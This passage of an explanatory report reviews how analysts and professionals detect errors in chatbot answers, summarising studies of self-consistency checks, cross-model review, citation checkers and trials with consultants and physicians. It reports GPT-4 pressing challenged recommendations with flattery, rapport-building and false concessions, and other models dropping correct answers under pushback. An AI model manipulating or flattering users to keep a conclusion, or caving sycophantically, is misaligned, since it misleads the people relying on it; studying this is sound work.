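Ten answers that all agree score 0. If six answers say nine years, two say twelve and two say seven, the score is about 1.4. Ten different answers score 3.3. A high score suggests that the model is guessing. Kalai and colleagues tested a simpler version of this safeguard, which asks twice and abstains if the answers disagree.

Neither version detects an error that the model makes every time. Suppose a model makes 20 errors. Ten are guesses among 20 equally likely values, and ten are mistakes that it repeats 95% of the time. Asking each question once more will produce a different answer for 9.5 of the guesses on average, but for only 0.5 of the repeated mistakes, so half the errors go undetected. Asking nine more times instead of once would still reveal fewer than four of the ten repeated mistakes on average.

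A chatbot can repeat the same mistake because a falsehood is common in its training text or because the software retrieves the same source each time. If the software always finds the same magazine article, the chatbot will name Karin Dahl every time. Agreement between answers is therefore good evidence that the model isn't guessing, but much weaker evidence that it is right. Disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but the analyst still needs a source to find out which.

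### Asking a second model

A second chatbot may have learned different facts or may search the web differently, so it can expose some errors that the first one repeats. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed or interviewed researchers, several of whom used more than one chatbot. One compared answers from ChatGPT and Gemini and was reassured to find "some common answer".

Agreement between two models is less reassuring the more often they make the same mistakes. Suppose each model gets 10% of questions wrong. If their errors are independent, both will be wrong on only 1% of questions. But if half of each model's errors come from a falsehood that both learned from the same web pages, both will give the same wrong answer on 5% of questions. Comparing their answers would then expose only about half of each model's errors.

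The analyst can also give the second model the first one's paragraph and ask it to find mistakes. This works best if the analyst also supplies the source documents. In Lijo's test with financial briefs, the AI reviewer corrected the wrong figure whenever it looked up a line that showed the figure was wrong, and missed errors when it didn't look. A reviewer without the documents can only compare the paragraph with what it learned in training or finds for itself.

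Models also tend to favor their own work. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports on a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce this preference and sometimes increased it.

This study had models choose the better of two drafts, which is a different task from checking a number against a table, so it doesn't show how many factual errors a model would miss. It does give the analyst a reason to choose a reviewer from a different developer and to ask it narrow questions. A model's preferences are less likely to affect its answer to "Does the survey give 25% for freezers?" than to "Is this paragraph good?"

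### Challenging the same chatbot

Users often respond to an answer they doubt by asking "Are you sure?" or objecting. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study of consultants at Boston Consulting Group who did this. Kate Kellogg of MIT and colleagues at Harvard and the University of Warwick gave the consultants GPT-4 and data on a fictitious company's clothing brands, and asked them to recommend one brand for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and classified how the chatbot responded when users questioned its suggestions.

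When a consultant challenged its recommendation, the chatbot usually defended it in three stages. It first added supporting statistics and analysis. If the consultant persisted, it apologized, flattered the consultant and gave assurances of its effort and openness, but kept the recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of arguments, claims of credibility and attempts at rapport. It might call an error minor, show its calculations or write "You are correct in your assessment" while keeping the same conclusion. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Validating LLM Output?* adds that the volume of unrequested analysis could overwhelm users and lead them to override their own judgment.

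Walsh reports 72 consultants, while Stackpole (2026), in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks*, reports 244. Both could be right if 244 people took part and 72 of them tried to validate the answers. The total of 4,339 prompts fits that reading, since it would be about 60 each for 72 people but only 18 each for 244.

Stephen Downes, who writes about online learning, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the task may not have had a correct answer. A business student might also defend a recommendation against a professor, and nobody would call that manipulation. The objection is a good one, because keeping to one of two reasonable investments isn't an error, so the study can't provide a detection rate for this method. It is better evidence that an analyst who asks for a correction may get more text to check instead.

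Newer models may behave differently. *Spontaneous Persuasion* (2026) examined everyday conversations with several models and found that the models most often used logical appeals and evidence to persuade. The topic and the choice of model affected the techniques much more than the user's conversational style did. Walsh passes on advice to ask chatbots for neutral, academic answers. This finding is some reason to doubt that wording alone will change much, although an explicit instruction may have more effect than a user's usual style.

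Chatbots can also back down too easily when a user disagrees. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) measured how often models abandoned their answer for the user's. They did so in 56.1% of cases on average when given a full written rebuttal, and in 84.5% when challenged in one casual style. Models were more likely to side with the challenger when the rebuttal came as a user's reply than when they compared both answers as a neutral judge. More detailed reasoning in the rebuttal also made them more likely to back down.

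A chatbot that withdraws statements this readily when challenged is no better as a check than one that never does. Suppose, as a made-up example, that a chatbot withdraws 80% of its wrong statements and 40% of its right ones when an analyst objects. If it has made ten wrong statements and 90 right ones, it will withdraw eight wrong ones and 36 right ones. An analyst who deleted everything it withdrew would be removing a real error less than one time in five.

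The chatbot's reply can still be useful if it contains something to check elsewhere. If the analyst asks where the 30% saving comes from, the chatbot may give a page number, which the analyst can look up in the annual report. One of the researchers in the study by Visani Scozzi and colleagues asked a chatbot whether a paper included a certain word, a question that a search of the paper can settle. If the analyst wants a model's opinion on a disagreement, it is better to put both versions into a new chat without saying which is whose.

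### Using a citation-checking program

A citation-checking program extracts the references from a document, looks up each one in a database and reports any it can't match. Some programs also use a language model to check whether the text of each source supports the claim. Charlotin built one of these checkers, PelAIkan, from work on the database of court rulings, and attaches its reports to some of the cases.

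Matching references against a database should catch the invented study of freezer lifetimes, and it takes no more effort for 200 references than for five. But it passes every real source, even if the document misreports it. Having a model compare claims with their sources could catch the leasing figure and perhaps the missing condition, but only if the model reads the source correctly. A user who sees only the model's verdict and explanation is in much the same position as the people who caught about 40% of wrong answers. If the program also displays the passage next to the claim, the user can compare the two.

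False alarms can take up much of the time that a reference-checking program saves. Suppose a document has 100 references, two of them fabricated, and the program flags 95% of fabricated references and 5% of real ones. It will flag about 1.9 fabricated references and 4.9 real ones, so only 28% of its warnings will be right. Looking up about seven references is still far better than searching for all 100 by hand, as long as the user doesn't start to dismiss the warnings and checks every one. A firm can estimate these rates before relying on a program by running it on a list of references that staff have already checked, with some invented ones added.

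### Asking an expert

Someone who follows the freezer business would probably know that Dahl had left, and might find it odd that customers lease a quarter of new freezers. An expert can also notice omissions, because they know what a description of the company should include. Axios reports that AI-written medical notes in a Yale study often left out important details, such as how long a patient had been having symptoms. A reader without medical training might not notice that these details were missing.

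Expertise doesn't help much with a plausible detail that the expert has no reason to remember. Few people in the industry would know Frostholm's exact sales growth, and 17% is no less believable than 20%. In the *EduPanel* experiment described earlier, experts caught only 44% of the planted errors. Experts may also notice an error and leave it uncorrected. Visani Scozzi and colleagues observed a researcher who saw that a chatbot's summary of a paper named the wrong version of a model, but left the mistake because it "amounts to the same thing". That was reasonable for private notes, but a reader of a published report might need to know the version.

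How the analyst asks also affects what an expert catches. An expert who is sent the finished paragraph and asked "Does this look right?" will probably read it through and react to whatever seems strange. Before sending the paragraph, the analyst could ask who runs Frostholm, how common leasing is and what a buyer of the company should worry about. The expert then has to answer from memory or look things up, and the analyst can compare the answers with what the chatbot wrote.

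## Why people miss errors in answers they have read

In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who could open the whole article still missed about a quarter of the wrong answers. Researchers have suggested several mental processes that could lead a reader to accept a wrong answer, but have assumed them more often than tested them.

### Four explanations

Shaw and Nave (2026) note in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* that automation bias, which means following a machine instead of looking for evidence, can cause two kinds of error. An error of commission is acting on a wrong suggestion, as the analyst did by putting the 6% growth rate in the memo. An error of omission is failing to act because the machine gave no warning. The analyst would make this kind of error if the chatbot didn't mention a ban on the freezers' refrigerant and the analyst therefore never looked for one.

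Anchoring is giving too much weight to the first answer one sees. An analyst who has read that growth is 6% and then finds a figure of 2% in a report may assume the report is wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* that a chatbot's single, authoritative answer can anchor even cautious users.

People may also miss errors because they treat text that is easy to read as more likely to be true, and a chatbot's false sentences are usually as easy to read as its true ones. Blanchard and colleagues cite psychological research on how ease of reading affects belief, including a finding that knowing a subject doesn't protect people from illusory truth, the tendency to believe a statement more if they have seen it before.

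Finally, people may read an answer to finish a task rather than to judge its claims. The analyst reads the paragraph to see whether it covers what the memo needs. Blanchard and colleagues cite research showing that people in cooperative conversation rarely consider whether a statement is true unless something prompts them to.

All four explanations predict that the analyst will accept the wrong growth rate, so each needs its own comparison.

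| Explanation | A comparison that would test it |
|---|---|
| Automation bias | The same wrong answer, presented as a chatbot's or as a person's |
| Anchoring | The same wrong answer, shown before or after people work out their own |
| Ease of reading | The same false claim, in smooth or clumsy wording |
| Reading to finish a task | The same text, given to people who have to use it or to people who have to judge it |

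The experiments below test whether wrong answers mislead people and which features of an answer make that more likely. They do not make any of the comparisons above.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave, at the Wharton School, offer a broader explanation. Psychologists often divide thinking into System 1, which is fast and intuitive, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Shaw and Nave add System 3, reasoning that an AI system does outside the brain. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with little scrutiny, in place of one's own intuition and deliberation. Someone who does this stops thinking about the problem, unlike someone who uses a calculator for one step of it. Shaw and Nave see cognitive surrender as a general dependence, and automation bias as a matter of particular errors.

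They tested the idea with seven puzzles adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, each with a tempting wrong answer. In a puzzle of this kind, a freezer and a shelf cost €1,100 together, and the freezer costs €1,000 more than the shelf. The tempting answer is that the shelf costs €100, but it costs €50. Participants could consult a chatbot running on GPT-4o or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation either way.

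In the first experiment, 121 of the 359 participants had no chatbot. The others consulted theirs on just over half the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% of the time if it was wrong. People without a chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with one solved 71% of the puzzles when it had the right answer and 32% when it had the wrong one. Having the chatbot also raised average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half its answers were wrong.

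In the second experiment, with 485 people, a 30-second limit on each puzzle lowered accuracy, but people who consulted the chatbot followed its wrong answers about as often with the limit (72% of the time) as without it (75%). In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the wrong answers the chatbot gave them, compared with 20% for other participants. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, so they had become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, not just warier. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and an analyst rarely gets such immediate feedback when a figure is wrong.

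Across all the experiments, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. People who did better on a short intelligence test, or who said they enjoyed demanding thinking, were less likely to.

#### Objections to the idea

The main objection is that the 80% figure doesn't show how often people gave up thinking. Shaw and Nave counted surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and then gave its wrong answer, which happened in 73% of the cases where the chatbot was consulted and wrong. But a participant might have worked on the puzzle, reached the tempting answer and then found that the chatbot agreed. In the first experiment, people without a chatbot got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted the chatbot were about as good at puzzles as everyone else, they could have given up to two-thirds of the wrong answers they shared with it without its help. The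 chatbot still did harm, because its wrong answers lowered accuracy to 14 percentage points below that of people without a chatbot.

Psychologists raised the general problem before Shaw and Nave did their work. Ball (2023) warned of pitfalls in inferring deliberation from people's answers to reasoning problems. Sherman and Klein (2023) argued that the two-system approach unnecessarily restricts theories of thinking, and that researchers must test which system's features a mental process has. Shaw and Nave's third system builds on that approach, so it has the same weakness.

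Following the chatbot was also a fairly good strategy. Based on the first experiment's figures, people using a chatbot that is right half the time would average about 51% accuracy, compared with 46% for people without it. Having the chatbot would lower overall accuracy only if it were wrong more than about 64% of the time. Shaw and Nave accept that deferring to a more accurate system can be sensible. But higher average accuracy is little reassurance to a firm that loses far more from one wrong figure than it gains from a right one.

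One session of seven puzzles also can't show lasting dependence. Blanchard and colleagues attribute the phrase "cognitive surrender" to a different 2026 paper, which uses it for the end state of a long process in which people come to let AI oversee their thinking. They consider it an open question whether this happens to people who use an organization's chatbot. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports the bolder claim that System 3 now influences decisions as much as intuition and deliberation do, but the experiments didn't compare those influences in everyday decisions.

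The puzzles also differ from most office work because they can be solved by thinking alone. Anyone who thinks hard enough about the freezer and the shelf can find the right price, but an analyst has to look up the growth rate of the freezer market. One who thinks about it at length without opening a source may still accept the 6%.

### The length of an answer

For *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 24 professionals to judge 15 GPT-5 answers to questions from a critical thinking test. One question was whether a statement about free speech depended on a particular assumption. Each answer gave reasoning, then a yes or no. Eight answers were correct. In the other seven, the researchers had changed the conclusion but left the reasoning intact. The answers ran from 42 to 150 words, and the researchers divided them into short, medium and long thirds.

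| Length of answer | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 72% | 75% |
| Medium | 81% | 46% |
| Long | 80% | 69% |

Using a statistical model, Friedman and colleagues estimated that participants did no better than guessing with short answers, accepting wrong conclusions about as often as right ones, and that they distinguished right from wrong much better with medium-length answers. The researchers suggest that a medium-length answer gives readers enough reasoning to engage with and doesn't overwhelm them.

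But the evidence for an ideal length is weak. The seven wrong answers were split among three groups, with only two or three per group on average, so one unusually easy question could account for much of the difference. The 95% confidence intervals for catching wrong answers overlap, at 36% to 71% for medium answers and 17% to 49% for long ones. The researchers also didn't write short, medium and long versions of the same answer, which would have separated the effect of length from that of the question.

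Participants in the experiment had no memo to complete, and the researchers asked them directly whether each answer was correct. They still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers of medium length and most of those of other lengths. This suggests that people miss many errors even without a task to finish, though having one may make them miss more.

### Explanations, sources and contradictions

The clearest evidence on how an answer's content affects whether people notice errors comes from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025). Each of 308 American adults answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, with help from a fictional chatbot. The researchers prepared its replies using ChatGPT and Perplexity, an AI search engine. Half of the chatbot's answers were wrong, half included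 an explanation, and half included links to three sources. These features appeared in every combination, which the researchers assigned to the questions at random. Participants could open the links but not search the web.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

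Explanations made people more likely to accept an answer, whether it was right or wrong. They also made people more confident and much less likely to want to ask a follow-up question. An explanation given with an answer may therefore discourage checking, much as a separate AI explanation did when Irons and colleagues offered one as a checking aid. By contrast, sources led people to accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones.

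The differences between the rows are more informative than the percentages, which probably don't apply to ordinary questions. Kim and colleagues chose questions that fewer than half the people in a pilot study had answered correctly, so Theta's wrong answers often seemed more plausible than its right ones.

The best combination depends on how often the chatbot is wrong. If it were wrong 5% of the time and people behaved as they did in the experiment, they would answer correctly 77% of the time with explanations and sources, and 71% with sources alone. But they would also miss more of the chatbot's errors with explanations and sources (77%) than with sources alone (68%). Sources alone would give better overall accuracy only if the chatbot were wrong more than about 43% of the time.

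#### Sources that few people open

Most participants (189 of 308) never opened any of the links, and 45 opened at least one for every answer that had them. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source gave the correct answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 20% for those who had no sources.

On these figures, nearly half of the benefit of showing sources when the answer was wrong came from cases in which nobody opened one. That is hard to explain if sources help only by making answers easier to check, though the difference between 24% and 20% may be due to chance. People also chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

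People may check more when someone is watching. In an earlier part of the research, 16 people used ChatGPT while describing their thoughts aloud to a researcher. They opened sources at a rate of 64%, compared with 26% in the online experiment. An office that observes its staff checking answers could easily overestimate how much they check when alone.

Theta's sources were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so the experiment doesn't show how people respond to fabricated or unsupported citations. Kim and colleagues suspect that bad sources could do harm by making an answer look more trustworthy. Participants were more confident in their final answers when Theta gave sources, including when Theta was wrong.

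#### Answers that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted those answers. The answer about Brazil was that more than two-thirds of South Americans live there, but the explanation gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones.

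A visible contradiction may therefore help, but most people either missed it or accepted the answer anyway. The contradictions happened to occur in the replies to three questions rather than being randomly assigned, and those questions may have been easier for other reasons. In Friedman and colleagues' study, the wrong answers also had reasoning that didn't fit the conclusion. Some participants noticed a "switch at the end", but others trusted the reasoning and accepted the conclusion.

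An analyst can catch a contradiction in an answer without an outside source. If a chatbot writes that Frostholm's sales rose 17%, from 35,000 to 42,000, the sentence contains the numbers needed to find the mistake. But readers have to do the calculation, and many errors, such as the growth rate in the original memo, don't contradict anything else in the answer.

### The model's confidence and the user's

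Suppose a model assigns a 60% probability to its figure for freezer sales being right, and such figures are right six times in ten. The chatbot writes the figure in a confident sentence, and an analyst who reads it feels 90% sure of it. The analyst could then skip a check that a 60% probability would have justified.

In *What large language models know and what people think they know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues compared models' confidence with what users believed the models knew. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the experiments found a consistent gap between the two. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's internal confidence, the gap narrowed and users became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The study tests a cause more directly than most of the research does, because it changed how the answers expressed confidence and then measured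 what users believed. Changing explanations this way works only as well as the model's internal confidence predicts whether it is right.

Users' confidence is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, participants rated their confidence after each puzzle, and the average rating was about the same whether the chatbot's answer was right or wrong. Still, each extra 10 points of confidence went with 22% higher odds of a correct answer, so the ratings were of some use.

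### Earlier errors and difficult tasks

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people rely less on an AI tool after seeing it make mistakes. The study used 577 American adults and a tool that draws diagrams from written instructions. Participants first watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five of them. The failures were on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. The bidding rules made it sensible to bid what they thought the chance was worth.

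Average bids were 27 cents after one failure, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. If the tool had kept succeeding at the same rate, the chance would have been worth 45, 35 and 25 cents on average. Participants therefore bid less than the tool's record justified, especially after a single failure, but additional failures lowered their bids by less than the record warranted. They may have had other reasons for bidding low, such as doubting their own ability to write the instructions.

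The researchers had expected failures on easy diagrams to put people off more than failures on hard ones, because easy failures make a tool seem unpredictable. Average bids were 23 cents after easy failures and 25 cents after hard ones, a difference that could be chance. Easy failures did lower people's stated expectations of AI slightly more, so the difficulty of the failed task may affect what people think of a tool without much affecting whether they use it.

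This experiment measured willingness to use a tool, not the ability to notice its errors. Participants could also see each failure, because they saw the intended diagram next to the result. An analyst who doesn't notice that the 6% growth rate is wrong doesn't learn from it that the tool can fail.

### What mouse and keyboard records show

Liu and colleagues recorded what people did before giving their final answers. The 77 participants, recruited from two universities and 22 years old on average, did three kinds of task with a chatbot that gave false information and defended it when challenged. They ranked 15 items by usefulness for surviving on the moon or in a desert, summarized a 700-word science article, and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The chatbot's version of the article had 11 planted errors, such as naming cells instead of particulates as what sneezing flushes out. Its travel advice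 had 20, including wrong admission prices.

A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and pauses. The researchers cut the records into pieces of 10 to 60 seconds and used software to group similar pieces. They looked for groups that came mostly from people who had relied heavily on the false information, or mostly from people who had not. For the summary and the trip, they measured overreliance by counting the planted errors left in the finished work. For the ranking, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot.

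| Task | People who relied more on the false information | People who relied less on it |
|---|---|---|
| Trip | Copied and pasted five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs, without editing | Copied and pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes revised the text |
| Summary and trip | No matching pattern | Read through the task page at the start |
| Ranking | Went back to the chatbot for each item, up to four times in ten seconds | Read the chatbot's reply, then ranked a series of items on their own |
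| Summary | Scrolled quickly to obvious places and pasted long passages | Made small changes at particular points in the text |
| Ranking | Paused, wrote the chatbot a follow-up question and then accepted its answer | No matching pattern |

Participants' accounts fit some of these patterns. One participant who relied little on the false information had asked the chatbot about conditions on the moon, then used the answers to rank the items. Another, who relied on it heavily, had argued with the chatbot until "it convinced me". This last pattern came from only nine people.

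The study can't show whether people would catch more errors if they read the task first and pasted less, because participants chose how to work. Interest in the task, for example, might lead someone both to read the instructions carefully and to notice errors, in which case making a bored person read the instructions might change nothing. Liu and colleagues point out that the 15-minute limit, the difficulty of the task, and differences in motivation and knowledge could all have produced the same behavior. To find out, an experimenter would have to assign people at random to read first or to start at once, and then compare the errors left in their work.

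The link between pasting and overreliance is also partly a result of how overreliance is measured. Anyone who pastes a whole itinerary and leaves it unedited keeps every planted error, so the amount pasted and the error count partly measure the same behavior. Blocking pasting at a firm might not prevent these errors, because staff could retype them.

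## Experiments in which professionals worked with faulty answers

Most participants in the experiments described so far were students or members of the public, who often knew little about the subject of the chatbot's answer. Professionals should have an advantage, because a doctor who already suspects the right diagnosis can compare it with a wrong one from the chatbot. But the results of trials with consultants, doctors and law students seem to conflict on how much such knowledge helps. In some trials people did better work with AI, while in others they followed bad advice or did worse than the AI would have done alone.

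Some of the disagreement arises because the experiments measure different things. Average quality covers all the work, including tasks where the chatbot was right, while the detection rate covers only the wrong answers. Harm is how much worse people do when the chatbot is wrong than they would have done without it. If a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis they would have reached anyway, they have missed an error, but the chatbot has done no harm. Measuring harm therefore requires a comparison with people working without the chatbot, which not every trial includes.

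### Consultants and a misleading business case

The best-known trial took place at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 758 of the firm's consultants, most of them early in their careers. The consultants first did a practice task without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each of them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and an overview of how to write good prompts. The model dates from April 2023, so the trial is weak evidence of what chatbots can do now, but it still shows how skilled people responded to a wrong answer.

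About half the consultants developed a new shoe in 18 tasks, ranging from brainstorming to writing a press release. GPT-4 did this kind of work well. Consultants without AI scored an average of 4.4 out of 10, those with GPT-4 5.7, and those who also had the overview 5.9. Consultants with AI also finished more of the tasks and worked about 25% faster. The half who had done worse on the practice task gained more, but the other half gained too. Graders scored creativity, analysis, writing and persuasiveness, so the higher scores don't show whether the work contained fewer false statements.

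The other 373 consultants had to recommend which of a fictional company's brands had the most potential for growth. They received a spreadsheet that seemed complete and notes from interviews with company insiders, and details in the notes changed the conclusion. The researchers chose a case that GPT-4 had got wrong in earlier tests, when given the instructions and files, rather than planting an error in its reply. *Centaurs and Cyborgs*, a post by one of the researchers on the blog One Useful Thing, describes the result as "a wrong, but convincing, answer" and reports that such a task was hard to find.

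| Group | Consultants | Right recommendation | Average score for coherence, out of 10 | Average minutes spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 129 | 84% | 5.9 | 38 |
| GPT-4 | 119 | 71% | 6.9 | 31 |
| GPT-4 and overview | 125 | 60% | 7.3 | 26 |

One group worked without AI, so the trial measures harm directly. Compared with that group, GPT-4 alone lowered the share of correct recommendations by 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 4 to 24), and GPT-4 with the overview lowered it by 24.5 points (about 14 to 35). The overview taught people to use GPT-4 rather than to check it, and may have encouraged them to rely on it more, but the difference between the two AI groups could be due to chance.

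The recommendations written with AI got higher coherence scores even though they were wrong more often, so work can appear to improve while more errors get through. The graders, who were other consultants from the firm and business students, judged how clear, persuasive and well argued each recommendation was without knowing which brand was right.

Graders rated recommendations written with GPT-4 as more coherent even when they were wrong. Among consultants who chose the wrong brand, those without GPT-4 averaged 5.3 for coherence, and those with it scored an estimated 1.4 to 1.8 points higher. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 therefore scored about 7, above the average of 6 for correct ones written without it. The estimate for wrong recommendations is imprecise because only 105 consultants made one. Still, a partner who read the reports without redoing the analysis could easily have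 preferred the wrong ones.

Most consultants with access to AI still recommended the right brand, even though the researchers had chosen the case to defeat GPT-4. The trial can't provide a detection rate, because some of them may have worked out the answer without seeing GPT-4's recommendation. The two AI groups had 244 members in total, the number Stackpole gives for the study of consultants who challenged a chatbot, so both sets of results probably describe the same people.

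### Doctors given planted errors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations along with conventional references. Qazi and colleagues left the recommendations unaltered for half the physicians and inserted errors into three of the six for the other half.

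Three physicians who didn't know which group a participant belonged to scored the answers, including the evidence for and against each diagnosis and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with unaltered advice and 73.3% with the planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Participants' first-choice diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1% with the planted errors, and the adjusted difference was 18.3 points.

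These averages seem to cover all six cases, but only three contained errors. If both groups did equally well on the other three, the whole difference came from the altered cases, and the physicians would have named the right diagnosis in about 62% of those, or 54% using the adjusted difference. So they probably reached the right diagnosis more than half the time when the advice was wrong. Some of these correct diagnoses didn't involve catching an error, because only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

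The trial doesn't show how much harm the errors did, because no group worked without ChatGPT. On the three altered cases, physicians received misleading advice and also missed the help that the other group got. If the two groups again did equally well on the unaltered cases, the average score on these three was about 62% with the errors and 85% without them. If unaided physicians would have scored 73%, for example, about half of that gap would come from the missing help and half from being misled. The trial also doesn't show whether training helped, because every participant had been trained.

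### A higher average with more losses inside it

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, used errors the model made itself rather than planted ones. They asked 46 physicians working in dermatology, from 21 countries, to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. Twenty of the physicians had at least ten years' experience after residency. The physicians first answered each question alone, then saw an answer from CORA, a retrieval system running on the Llama 4 Scout model, with the passages it cited. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's answer and could then change their own answer.

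Physicians were right 70.8% of the time before seeing CORA's answer and 82.6% afterwards. Of the 46 physicians, 37 improved and one got worse. The result is less reassuring when the 736 decisions are split by whether CORA was right. The first two rows of the table are calculated from counts that Chanda and colleagues published.

| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right before seeing it | Physician right after seeing it |
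|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 473 (73%) | 577 (90%) |
| Wrong | 92 | 48 (52%) | 31 (34%) |
| All decisions | 736 | 521 (71%) | 608 (83%) |

When CORA was wrong, the physicians' accuracy fell by about 18 percentage points. Their average accuracy still rose by 12 points overall because CORA was right seven times as often as it was wrong. If physicians kept responding in the same way, CORA would have to be wrong almost half the time before it lowered their average. It is therefore very hard to tell from average accuracy that a tool is leading people into new errors. Chanda and colleagues cite a systematic review of 519 studies of language models in healthcare, more than 95% of which used accuracy as their main measure.

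Physicians also rejected a lot of good advice. In 171 decisions, they were wrong and CORA was right, and they kept their wrong answer in 61 of these. In the 48 decisions where they were right and CORA was wrong, they gave up the right answer 17 times. Underreliance led to more than three times as many wrong answers as overreliance did. Always copying CORA would have given an accuracy of 87.5%, about five percentage points higher than the physicians achieved with its help.

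But if physicians had always copied CORA's answers, they would have lost all 48 of the right answers that conflicted with them, including the 31 they kept. Losing a right answer may also matter more than rejecting good advice, because it is an error that wouldn't have happened without the tool, while a patient whose physician rejects good advice is no worse off than if the tool didn't exist.

#### Passages that seemed to support a wrong answer

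When the physicians thought that none of the cited passages supported CORA's wrong answer, they kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 decisions. When they thought that at least one did, they kept it in only eight of 23. Chanda and colleagues suggest that a passage about the right disease or drug can make an answer look well supported even when the passage lacks the evidence to establish it. The €2.1 billion figure in the analyst's memo had a similar problem.

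In the earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues, adding sources made people accept fewer wrong answers. The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without sources. Every answer in the dermatology study had sources, and Chanda and colleagues compared physicians who found the passages convincing with those who didn't. Physicians who already leaned toward CORA's answer may have judged the passages more generously. If so, their ratings were partly a result of being persuaded, not the cause of it.

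The numbers are also small. The physicians kept their right answer in 65% of all 48 conflicts with a wrong CORA answer (95% confidence interval 51% to 78%). Because everyone answered first alone and then with CORA, some changes may have come from seeing the question again.

### Good advice that goes unused

Other medical trials have found that doctors with a chatbot do worse than the chatbot alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) compared doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine who had access to GPT-4 with doctors who used conventional resources. Access to GPT-4 made no statistically significant difference to their diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well by itself, according to the research summary in *AI Consilium* (2026), a paper that tests AI models on medical second opinions.

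Later trials were more favorable to doctors working with AI. In one trial on decisions about patient care, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher than doctors without it but took longer. In a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first or second opinion. Doctors with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone in either trial. *AI Consilium* also describes meta-analyses from 2026 in which doctors with AI did better on average than doctors without it on several measures of diagnosis. The benefit varied by model and type of case, and publication bias may have inflated it.

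Doctors working with a chatbot may get a low combined score because they reject good advice. Medical Economics describes research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate, and reports that the effect is strongest among highly trained experts. The doctors may also never have received the good advice, because they left details out of their question or didn't ask about the hardest part of the case. The score alone doesn't show which happened. Chanda and colleagues could count rejections because every physician saw the system's answer.

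People without medical training have the same problem, so pride in one's expertise can't be the whole explanation. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which members of the public used leading models to identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. Those who used the models did worse than the models alone, and no better than people who used their usual resources.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies published from 2023 to 2025 on AI-drafted replies to patients. In trials at working clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all the ones they did use before sending them. The drafts were usually longer than the doctors' own replies and didn't consistently save time.

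This much editing doesn't show that doctors catch the errors, because a doctor can shorten a draft and soften its tone but leave a wrong dose in place. Studies in the review often measured how many characters a doctor changed or how long the message was, and neither measure shows whether a false statement remained. To find that out, researchers have to know which drafts contained errors and check for those errors in the messages doctors sent.

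### Law students and finished legal work

Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Powered Lawyering*, counted the errors left in finished work. Their trial used law students rather than practicing lawyers, 127 of them from the universities of Minnesota and Michigan. They completed six tasks developed with working lawyers, such as writing to a client or analyzing a complaint. According to Law Quadrangle (2025), a magazine from Michigan's law school, each student did two tasks without AI, two with OpenAI's o1-preview model and two with Vincent AI, a legal tool that uses retrieval. The researchers randomized which tool went with which task. They planted no errors, so any hallucinations came from the tools or the students.

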